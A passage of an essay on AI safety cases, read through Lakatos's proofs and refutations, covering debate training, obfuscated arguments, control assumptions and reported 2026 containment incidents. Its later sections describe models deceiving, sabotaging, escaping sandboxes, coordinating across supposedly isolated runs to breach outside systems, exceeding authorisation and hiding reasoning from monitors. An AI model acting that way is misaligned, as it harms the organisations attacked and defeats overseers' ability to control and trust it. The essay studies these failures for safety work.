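One pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the network. No edge or corner disappears, so the third step of the proof is wrong as stated, but the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample. A global counterexample refutes the formula itself. Another pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2, and a picture frame gives 0.

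The pupils disagree about what to do next. One wants to give up the formula. Another, Delta, replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, and he produces a new definition to exclude each new exception. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. A classmate suggests that Delta might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2.

In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta accepts the exceptions and restricts the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher reminds him of two pyramids joined along an edge, for which V − E + F is 3 instead of 2. The mathematician Lhuilier also missed this exception in the list he published in 1812–13, and nobody noticed it for twenty years. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. The teacher objects that Beta still can't be sure he has excluded every exception, and that he may have excluded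 many solids for which the formula is true. Beta has also ignored the proof, which he could have used to find the cause of the exceptions.

A pupil called Rho reinterprets the exceptions. One spiky solid, counted as having 12 star-shaped faces, gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Rho counts 60 triangular faces instead and gets 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

The teacher prefers to look for the step of the proof that the exception breaks, which Lakatos calls the guilty lemma. Here it is the first step, because a picture frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat. The teacher makes this step a condition, so the formula is now said to hold for every polyhedron that can be stretched flat after losing a face. *An Examination of Counterexamples* summarises the method and adds that the guilty lemma may previously have been hidden, as A2 was in the company's first argument.

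### Which repairs make the system safer?

The company could copy Delta by deciding that a dangerous order does not count as serious harm if a pharmacist stops it, or that orders with real patient numbers are not "normal use". This would preserve the argument but leave patients in as much danger as before. A new definition improves a safety argument only if the old one failed to express what everyone meant, as when Breaker complained that no test involved a hospital on the Moon.

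Beta would promise no serious harm except in drug orders. This makes people safer if the company also prevents the system from placing drug orders. If hospitals keep using the system to order drugs, the new claim may be true, but it doesn't cover the danger from those orders. The teacher's objections apply here too. Breaker may find the same fault in blood-test requests next week, and limiting the claim to a modest task such as drafting letters would give up many harmless uses without guaranteeing that the letters are safe.

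Like Rho, the company could say that people have misread the case and that the alarming dose was right for that patient. Sometimes this will be correct, but it is a factual claim, so the company should check it with the pharmacist.

Making the guilty lemma a condition of the safety claim usually helps most. The company's new condition might be that the system double-checks every dose, whatever the patient number looks like. Engineers can test this by running the same orders with both kinds of patient number, and can retrain the system if it fails. The company has to make its condition true, whereas the teacher only had to say which solids the formula covers. The company also has to avoid empty conditions, such as "The system is safe provided that it behaves safely in use." That claim is true by definition, as the formula would be if a polyhedron were defined as a solid that satisfies it,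 so it gives the engineers nothing to test or fix.

Lakatos's later work on science suggests a way to judge a series of repairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he considered a research programme progressive if each new version of its theory predicts something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. If the company thinks it has stopped the system from relying on quirks of the tests, it should predict that doses will still be checked when the date changes or the pharmacy rejects an order. If the company needs a new patch after each of these trials, it has probably not understood the fault.

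Lakatos also defended scientists who kept a theory despite contrary evidence. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody could detect the shift until better instruments revealed it in 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus. Astronomers were right to persist with the theory. The company can likewise keep working on its idea in the laboratory, but it can't rely on the idea to protect patients in the meantime.

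### Can a good theory overrule a counterexample?

Counterexamples in philosophy often rest only on a strong intuition that a theory gives the wrong answer about some case, whereas everyone in Lakatos's class can count the corners of a hollow cube. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that a good enough theory can justify rejecting such an intuition.

Weatherson's main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people would say she doesn't know the time. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, and usually treat them as fatal to the theory. Weatherson thinks this may be too hasty. Besides counterexamples, he would consider whether a theory has unacceptable consequences, whether it defines its subject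 in terms that matter for other theories, and whether it is simple. A theory that contradicts nearly all our intuitions is false, but one that does well in these other ways can correct a few of them. People once thought whales were fish, and changed their minds because a better classification grouped animals by more important similarities. Weatherson adds that a counterexample does less damage if someone can explain why people misjudge it. He also mentions that many people discount obscure or fantastic cases.

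In a related argument, Mizrahi uses Duhem's problem to conclude that a counterexample shows only that the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. One such assumption is that intuitions about imaginary cases are a good guide to the truth.

Most of this does not carry over to safety. Weatherson defines a counterexample by what most people would intuitively judge about a case. But a patient who receives ten times the right dose is in danger whatever anyone's intuitions are, and the company cannot defend its argument by pointing out that it is simple and systematic. A far-fetched case matters less to the company only because it is less likely to happen.

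Weatherson's argument does apply to Breaker's judgement that an imagined case could really happen. That judgement is often an intuition, and a theory of how AI systems learn could correct it if the theory had a record of correct predictions. Simplicity would not be enough, since a simple theory can still be wrong about the next system.

### Why a counterexample is not a prediction

Researchers may abandon a proposal too soon if they treat Breaker's counterexample as a prediction of what will happen. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski says that a plan that relies on systems wireheading (manipulating their own reward signal) would be "approximately as doomed" as a plan that relies on them not wireheading.

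Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments whether the two failures are equally probable. They don't have to be for Breaker's objections to hold. Suppose a training method has a 30 per cent chance of producing a system that wireheads. A plan that needs the system not to wirehead then has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and a plan that needs it to wirehead has a 70 per cent chance. The first plan is better, but both exceed a 5 per cent limit on the risk of failure, so Breaker can object to both without predicting whether the system will wirehead.

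The counterexample doesn't establish that training by reward is hopeless, but Builder has to show that a system trained this way will not adopt the reward signal as its goal. Demski notes that researchers have already seen systems do this kind of thing in some cases, and says he would worry about it in highly capable systems even if nobody had ever seen it.

### Turner's objection

Turner mainly objects to what happens over many rounds. Breaker describes a speculative danger, and Builder drops the simple approach and looks for one that would be safe even if the danger were real. Then Breaker describes another danger. Turner thinks researchers who work this way end up exploring a "tiny and contorted" part of the possible solutions and lose touch with the real problem.

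In Turner's example, researchers first train a network to predict and imitate, so that it acquires ordinary concepts such as "diamond". Then they reward it for approaching diamonds. Breaker objects that the network might learn to pursue the reward instead. Turner conjectures that at this stage the network has a general concept of training but no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would therefore strengthen a tendency to approach diamonds. Once that tendency was earning the reward, training would put little pressure on the network to develop a separate tendency to seek reward.

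Turner admits that this argument could be wrong, but he would like researchers to ask which details of training make it right or wrong. He thinks they often conclude instead that simple training by reward won't work. As an experiment, he suggests finding the concepts that influence the network's decisions and then watching how training by reward changes their role. If researchers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, he says, they should tally the probabilities as they stand, but while they have time to learn more, they don't have to treat their uncertainty as fixed.

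Demski replied that Builder is free to make this argument. If Breaker's objection depends on something an experiment could settle, Builder can run the experiment next. He compared the game to a search in which players examine the most promising options first, record how good each one looks, and return to discarded options if the others turn out worse. He suspected Turner had noticed that players are biased toward treating every counterexample as conclusive and never returning to the options they discarded.

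Turner largely accepted this. He said he had been criticising the method as he remembered people practising it, not an ideal version, and agreed that his main point was that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty.

### What a test is worth

A simple calculation shows how much researchers can lose by dropping an approach before testing it. Suppose approach X has a 40 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption, and fails only if the assumption is false. A perfect test would reveal whether it is. Fallback Y has a 30 per cent chance of failure that no research can reduce. If the two are independent, the options are:

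| Plan | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Use X without testing it | 40% |
| Drop X and use Y | 30% |
| Test X, and use Y only if X fails the test | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |

The best plan is to start with X and switch to Y if X's assumption turns out to be false. This plan fails only if the assumption is false and Y fails as well. A researcher who only compares X with Y will drop X, because Y currently looks more likely to work.

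The benefit is smaller if the same cause could make both fail. If Y fails only when X's assumption is also false, the third plan fails 30 per cent of the time and testing has no benefit.

A less reliable test also helps less. Suppose it never rejects a true assumption, but misses a false one a quarter of the time. The chance of using X by mistake is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. The chance of correctly rejecting X and then having Y fail is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The total is 19 per cent, still well below the 30 per cent risk of going straight to Y. But if the test misses more than about 64 per cent of false assumptions, using X whenever X passes is riskier than going straight to Y.

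Researchers may have to decide before a test could finish, in which case Y is the better choice. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance if hospitals are already using a faulty system that X or Y would replace. In this example, if waiting adds more than 18 percentage points to the chance of disaster, the company should use Y at once. For some assumptions, the only conclusive test is to use the system for real, and the first failure could be catastrophic.

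Even 12 per cent is more than double the company's 5 per cent budget, so the company might have to reject all three plans. Demski compares this to asking someone with no training to design a bridge in a day. That person's best response is usually to deliver no design. He thinks the same about powerful AI, provided that not building it is an option.

### Do tests on today's systems tell us about later ones?

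Demski and Turner continued to disagree about how much experiments can reveal. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because he didn't see how anyone could generalise with high confidence from today's systems to highly capable ones. He compared this to guessing what lies over the next hill by exploring only this side. He thought many of Turner's beliefs would make sense if humans, current AI and future AI all belonged to one fairly uniform range of minds, but he was unwilling to assume that.

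In their dispute about the diamond example, Demski accepted that Turner's conjecture was reasonable for small networks. But he argued that in a large enough network, some part will happen to model the training process from the start, and training will have to favour the other parts over it. Turner expected training to strengthen simpler tendencies first, so the system might eventually model its own training, and perhaps deceive people, but not right away. Demski said a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded parts that model training would basically solve the problem of deceptive systems, but as far as he knew, nobody had found one, despite trying. Turner replied that Demski's argument would count against any training objective, even a perfect one, though he granted that this didn't make it less credible. He rejected the argument partly because Demski had singled out systems that model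 their own training, when early training could strengthen a huge range of other motivations.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives both Turner and Demski some support. Shah and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI progress is approximately continuous, which helps Turner's case a little because steady progress makes it easier to catch flawed assumptions by testing. But their evidence concerns systems' capabilities, and Turner and Demski disagree about what systems will try to do.

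The 2026 impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues supports Demski's position, because it shows that strategies based only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system. But it doesn't rule out methods that use the network's internals, such as Turner's proposed experiment and Christiano's search for mechanistic explanations.

Nobody has established whether the faults that worry Demski appear only in systems far more capable than the ones researchers can test, or develop gradually. If they appear only in those systems, the test will miss them every time, and relying on a pass means accepting the whole 40 per cent risk in the calculation with X and Y. If they develop gradually, tests on progressively larger models could reveal them before they become dangerous.

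### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues adopted the worst-case standard partly because a method might fail with little warning. If experiments can't reveal the fault in time, researchers have to find it by reasoning.

The other main reason was speed, since researchers can reject most algorithms on paper using simple cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that by working this way it may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic AI models.

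Turner's diamond proposal could be such a strategy. It depends on real networks learning some things before others. In a simplified case that leaves out this order, Breaker can always describe a network that pursues the reward, so the proposal fails even if no real network would turn out that way. The rules allow Builder to demand a test case that includes the missing feature, but Builder first has to know that the feature matters, which researchers often discover by experiment. Christiano himself thought in 2021 that there might be an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He wanted researchers to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

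How much a team loses by rejecting every proposal that fails in the worst case depends on whether any proposal passes. Suppose a team has 100 proposals, of which five would work in practice and one of those five would work even in the worst case. Checking a proposal on paper takes a day, and testing it properly takes three months. The team would reject four good proposals but find the fifth within 100 days, whereas testing all 100 would take 25 years. If none of the 100 worked in the worst case, the team would reject them all, including the five that would work in practice. It should then go back through its rejections, as Demski recommends, and start testing the proposals whose counterexamples depended on something that real networks may never do.

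## How have the assumptions in AI safety cases held up?

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems. Since 2018, researchers have gone through several rounds of finding counterexamples to it and repairing it, and they have built a safety case around the result. More recently, AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their own training, and events in 2026 tested two common assumptions.

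### Debate and the honest debater

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge work they can't check directly. Two AI systems take opposite sides on a question, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a step that uses code from a shared library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

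The debaters follow only one path through all the objections and replies. That path is good evidence about the whole argument only if an honest debater can steer the debate towards a false step whenever there is one. The 2018 proposal ensured this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. People could then judge questions even if the full argument for the answer was far too long to write out. Real systems have limited computing power, but the researchers hoped that capable debaters would still know where to look for the false step.

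### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the debaters and argued about physics questions. The researchers found remedies for some dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning was convenient, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that claim. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

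A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: it has no factor below some number X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works in formal logic. Let F be a false claim. The dishonest debater picks another claim, A, that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, and argues:

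- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first statement is false. So exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each statement again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false, so each has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. Those chances add up to 100 per cent, but the judge sees only the statement at the end of the path, which is almost certainly true.

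A long honest argument can look much like a dishonest one. It also has many steps that could be wrong, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be an error somewhere. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, a judge would have had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a step to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

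They conceded that a judge might spot the trick with RSA-2048, because finding factors is much harder than checking a proof about a primality test. They found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. They concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the second debater's job. In their version, a prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she scores more points the further off he was. A person judges the claim at the last level.

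Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a probability of 90 per cent. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error the same way at the next level, he is off by about 1 point. Alice earns very little, because she can't show that Bob has misjudged a particular part without knowing where the flaw is.

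Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she does unless she divides a claim into many parts at once. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts at a time.

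The new rules create a problem for honest provers. Bob can defeat a correct argument by being slightly doubtful about every part of it. To rule this out, the researchers assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being changed, then:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

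The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10, and its total doubt can be as high as the sum of the doubts about each part. An argument that can lose some parts and still hold has a lower ρ. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Ten of the 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 per cent, even if the mistakes coincide in the worst possible way. If the argument needed all 40 studies, its chance of failing could be as high as 40 per cent.

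Sensitivity also makes training harder. The proof guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With five levels, that is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4, but 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. The smaller this reward is, the more computing power Bob needs to keep a dishonest Alice from earning as much.

If an argument is not stable, Alice loses even when she is right. So if the stability assumption fails, people lose useful answers but aren't led to accept false ones. The loss could still be large. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

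The proof also had to be corrected. In an early version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras defined stability using the probability of each part given the others, which made their main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found the error, changed the definition to use each part's overall probability, and became co-authors. The corrected theorem supports the same approach.

### A safety case for debate

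Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked out what else a developer would have to show. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent by debate and keeps it in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send in a question, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the datacentre is reset. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

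| Claim | What it assumes | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible | Ordinary training can find the best strategies, and the agent does not hold back good moves to stop training from reinforcing them | Open. There are several ideas for detecting an agent that holds back, but no reliable method |
| An agent that debates this well is nearly always correct | Obfuscated arguments don't win, human judges have no large systematic errors, and the arguments are stable | Partly supported by the corrected proof. The assumptions about judges and stability are open |
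| The agent's error rate stays low in use | Training continues during use and corrects any change in behaviour | Plausible if the company sets the training up correctly, but only where a few errors can't be disastrous |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the agent can't coordinate across separate runs | Open, and events in 2026 make the second assumption harder to defend |

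Experiments have tested parts of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues report that debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but that this improvement had not carried over to cases without such a gap. A research update from July 2026, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reports that training improved the answers but that debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

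The fourth claim depends on a calculation that assumes bad actions occur independently. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, of which one on average is bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that wants to cause harm might behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth. The average is still one per run, but the chance of sabotage in any given run is 10 per cent.

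The problem is worse if the agent can continue in one run what it began in another, because ten ordinary runs would then be enough. Buhl and colleagues state that the argument works only if runs are isolated from one another. They note that this isolation could fail if the agent interferes with the reset, or if copies of it reason alike and so coordinate without communicating.

Buhl and colleagues call the whole argument "not strong with current techniques". They leave the evidence blank where they have none, including for the assumption that the arguments are stable. They treat each claim as true or false for ease of presentation, but recommend that a real safety case use probabilities.

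### What companies have published

Anthropic published hypothetical safety cases in 2024 and listed the assumptions of its scenario. One was that the developers couldn't rule out that the model could deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. This assumption is cautious, because the argument doesn't become weaker if the model turns out to be less capable than that.

OpenAI's safety procedure in 2025 relied on reports about what a model can do and reports about the safeguards against misuse and accidents. An internal advisory group judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and management made the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Outsiders could read the reports but had no formal part in the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that some developers and outside researchers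 have begun exploring ways to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case for the training process itself. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, keep it contained while it trains, and monitor what it does. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training has to stop. The company's A2, the assumption that its system behaves in use as it does in tests, could benefit from a similar limit.

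OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and said that new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves to public use. The company's advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

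Outside critics have disputed both the timing and the strength of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that researchers have designed alignment safety cases mainly to justify a finished system, not to guide its development. A safety case for training partly meets this objection. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did not know whether OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice.

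Mowshowitz was writing just after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. A safety argument is worth more if the developer will abandon it when the evidence contradicts it, and here OpenAI did hold back a product. It had other reasons to do so, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users.

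OpenAI describes its protections as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. On a generous reading, good training, containment or monitoring would each be enough alone, which gives the argument a safety margin of 2. But the layers could easily fail together, because a model whose training has gone wrong may both look for gaps in its containment and try to evade monitoring.

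### Isolated test environments

Developers test models in sandboxes, environments meant to limit what a program can reach. Safety arguments for dangerous tests often assume that the sandbox works, because then the model can't do harm outside it, whatever it tries.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this assumption failed with a model built to work alone for long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model had instructions to share its results only on the company's messaging system, but it got around the sandbox and also posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same kind of barrier. Their good record was therefore partly due to their lack of persistence, and was weaker evidence that the sandbox was secure than it seemed.

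OpenAI paused the model's use and built new tests from the failures. It had been monitoring individual actions, but some failures consisted of steps that each looked acceptable, so it added a monitor that checks the whole sequence. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity.

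A more serious failure came to light in the same month. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents coordinated when their developers believed that they couldn't, which the safety case by Buhl and colleagues has to rule out, although that case concerns a different, hypothetical research agent.

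Anthropic had trouble with isolation too. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that staff had misconfigured. A stronger sandbox might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but misconfiguration can defeat even a well-designed sandbox, so a safety case also needs evidence that staff have set up each test as planned.

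OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also changed its argument, and now says it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to escape, and monitors them in case they succeed.

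This replaces one assumption with another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The revised argument must assume that the monitor notices an escape and that the escaped system can't do serious harm in about an hour. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing that it covers.

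OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to respond, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the replay is little evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar ones.

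A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring had worked on a new case, as Lakatos would want from a good repair, but the containment had failed again even after OpenAI had strengthened it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, which shortens only the last part of the hour.

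### A model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Developers who rely on this monitoring assume that the written reasoning reliably shows what the model is doing, and it often does. In one of the incidents with OpenAI's long-running model, the model stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get around a security check.

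The assumption becomes riskier if models write down less of what matters. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

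A developer might not notice the change. Suppose a hypothetical monitor catches 95 per cent of cheating that the model mentions and 20 per cent of cheating that it doesn't. If the model mentions 90 per cent of its attempts, the monitor catches (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.2), or 87.5 per cent of them. If a newer model cheats just as often but mentions only half its attempts, the monitor catches 57.5 per cent. The developer would see about a third fewer alerts and could conclude that the newer model cheats less.

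Planted cases can reveal the difference, unless the model recognises them and behaves differently.

OpenAI has responded partly by protecting the written reasoning. Its September guidelines recommend that automated graders not see it during training, since a model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well. The company also no longer relies on the written reasoning alone. Its monitors look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, and other AI systems investigate the actions that follow. These checks can be wrong too, but they may catch what a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

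In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer would then have to show that monitoring works before building something more capable. This turns the doubtful step into an explicit condition, which is the repair Lakatos's teacher preferred.

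The condition needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and that the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits.

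### Which failures did people foresee?

A failure that somebody described in advance is evidence that listing assumptions can work, even if nobody acted on the warning. The record is mixed:

| Failure | Earlier warning | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments in debate | Irving and others had raised the general problem years before | Deliberate tests with human debaters |
| A long-running model leaves its sandbox | OpenAI had listed the general type of risk in 2025 | Monitored use inside the company, after evaluations had missed it |
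| Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI had listed the general type of risk, and Buhl and colleagues had warned that separate runs might coordinate | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later |
| A model in training reaches the internet in September | The July incident | Monitoring set up for this purpose |
| Written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had suggested in 2025 that developers state this assumption | OpenAI's own research |

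Of these cases, only the Hugging Face attack was discovered because of its victim, which makes it the closest to an accidental discovery. OpenAI had partly anticipated the danger. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards" as areas that could pose risks of severe harm, but lists them as research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests, rather than with the risks it already tracked.

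A general warning such as "Models may undermine safeguards" doesn't tell the people running a cybersecurity evaluation what to check before they start. Buhl and colleagues were much more specific. Fourteen months before the attack, they named the assumption that separate runs can't coordinate and said which claim would fail without it. But their warning was part of a safety case for an imaginary system, so somebody would have had to ask whether a real evaluation depended on the same assumption.
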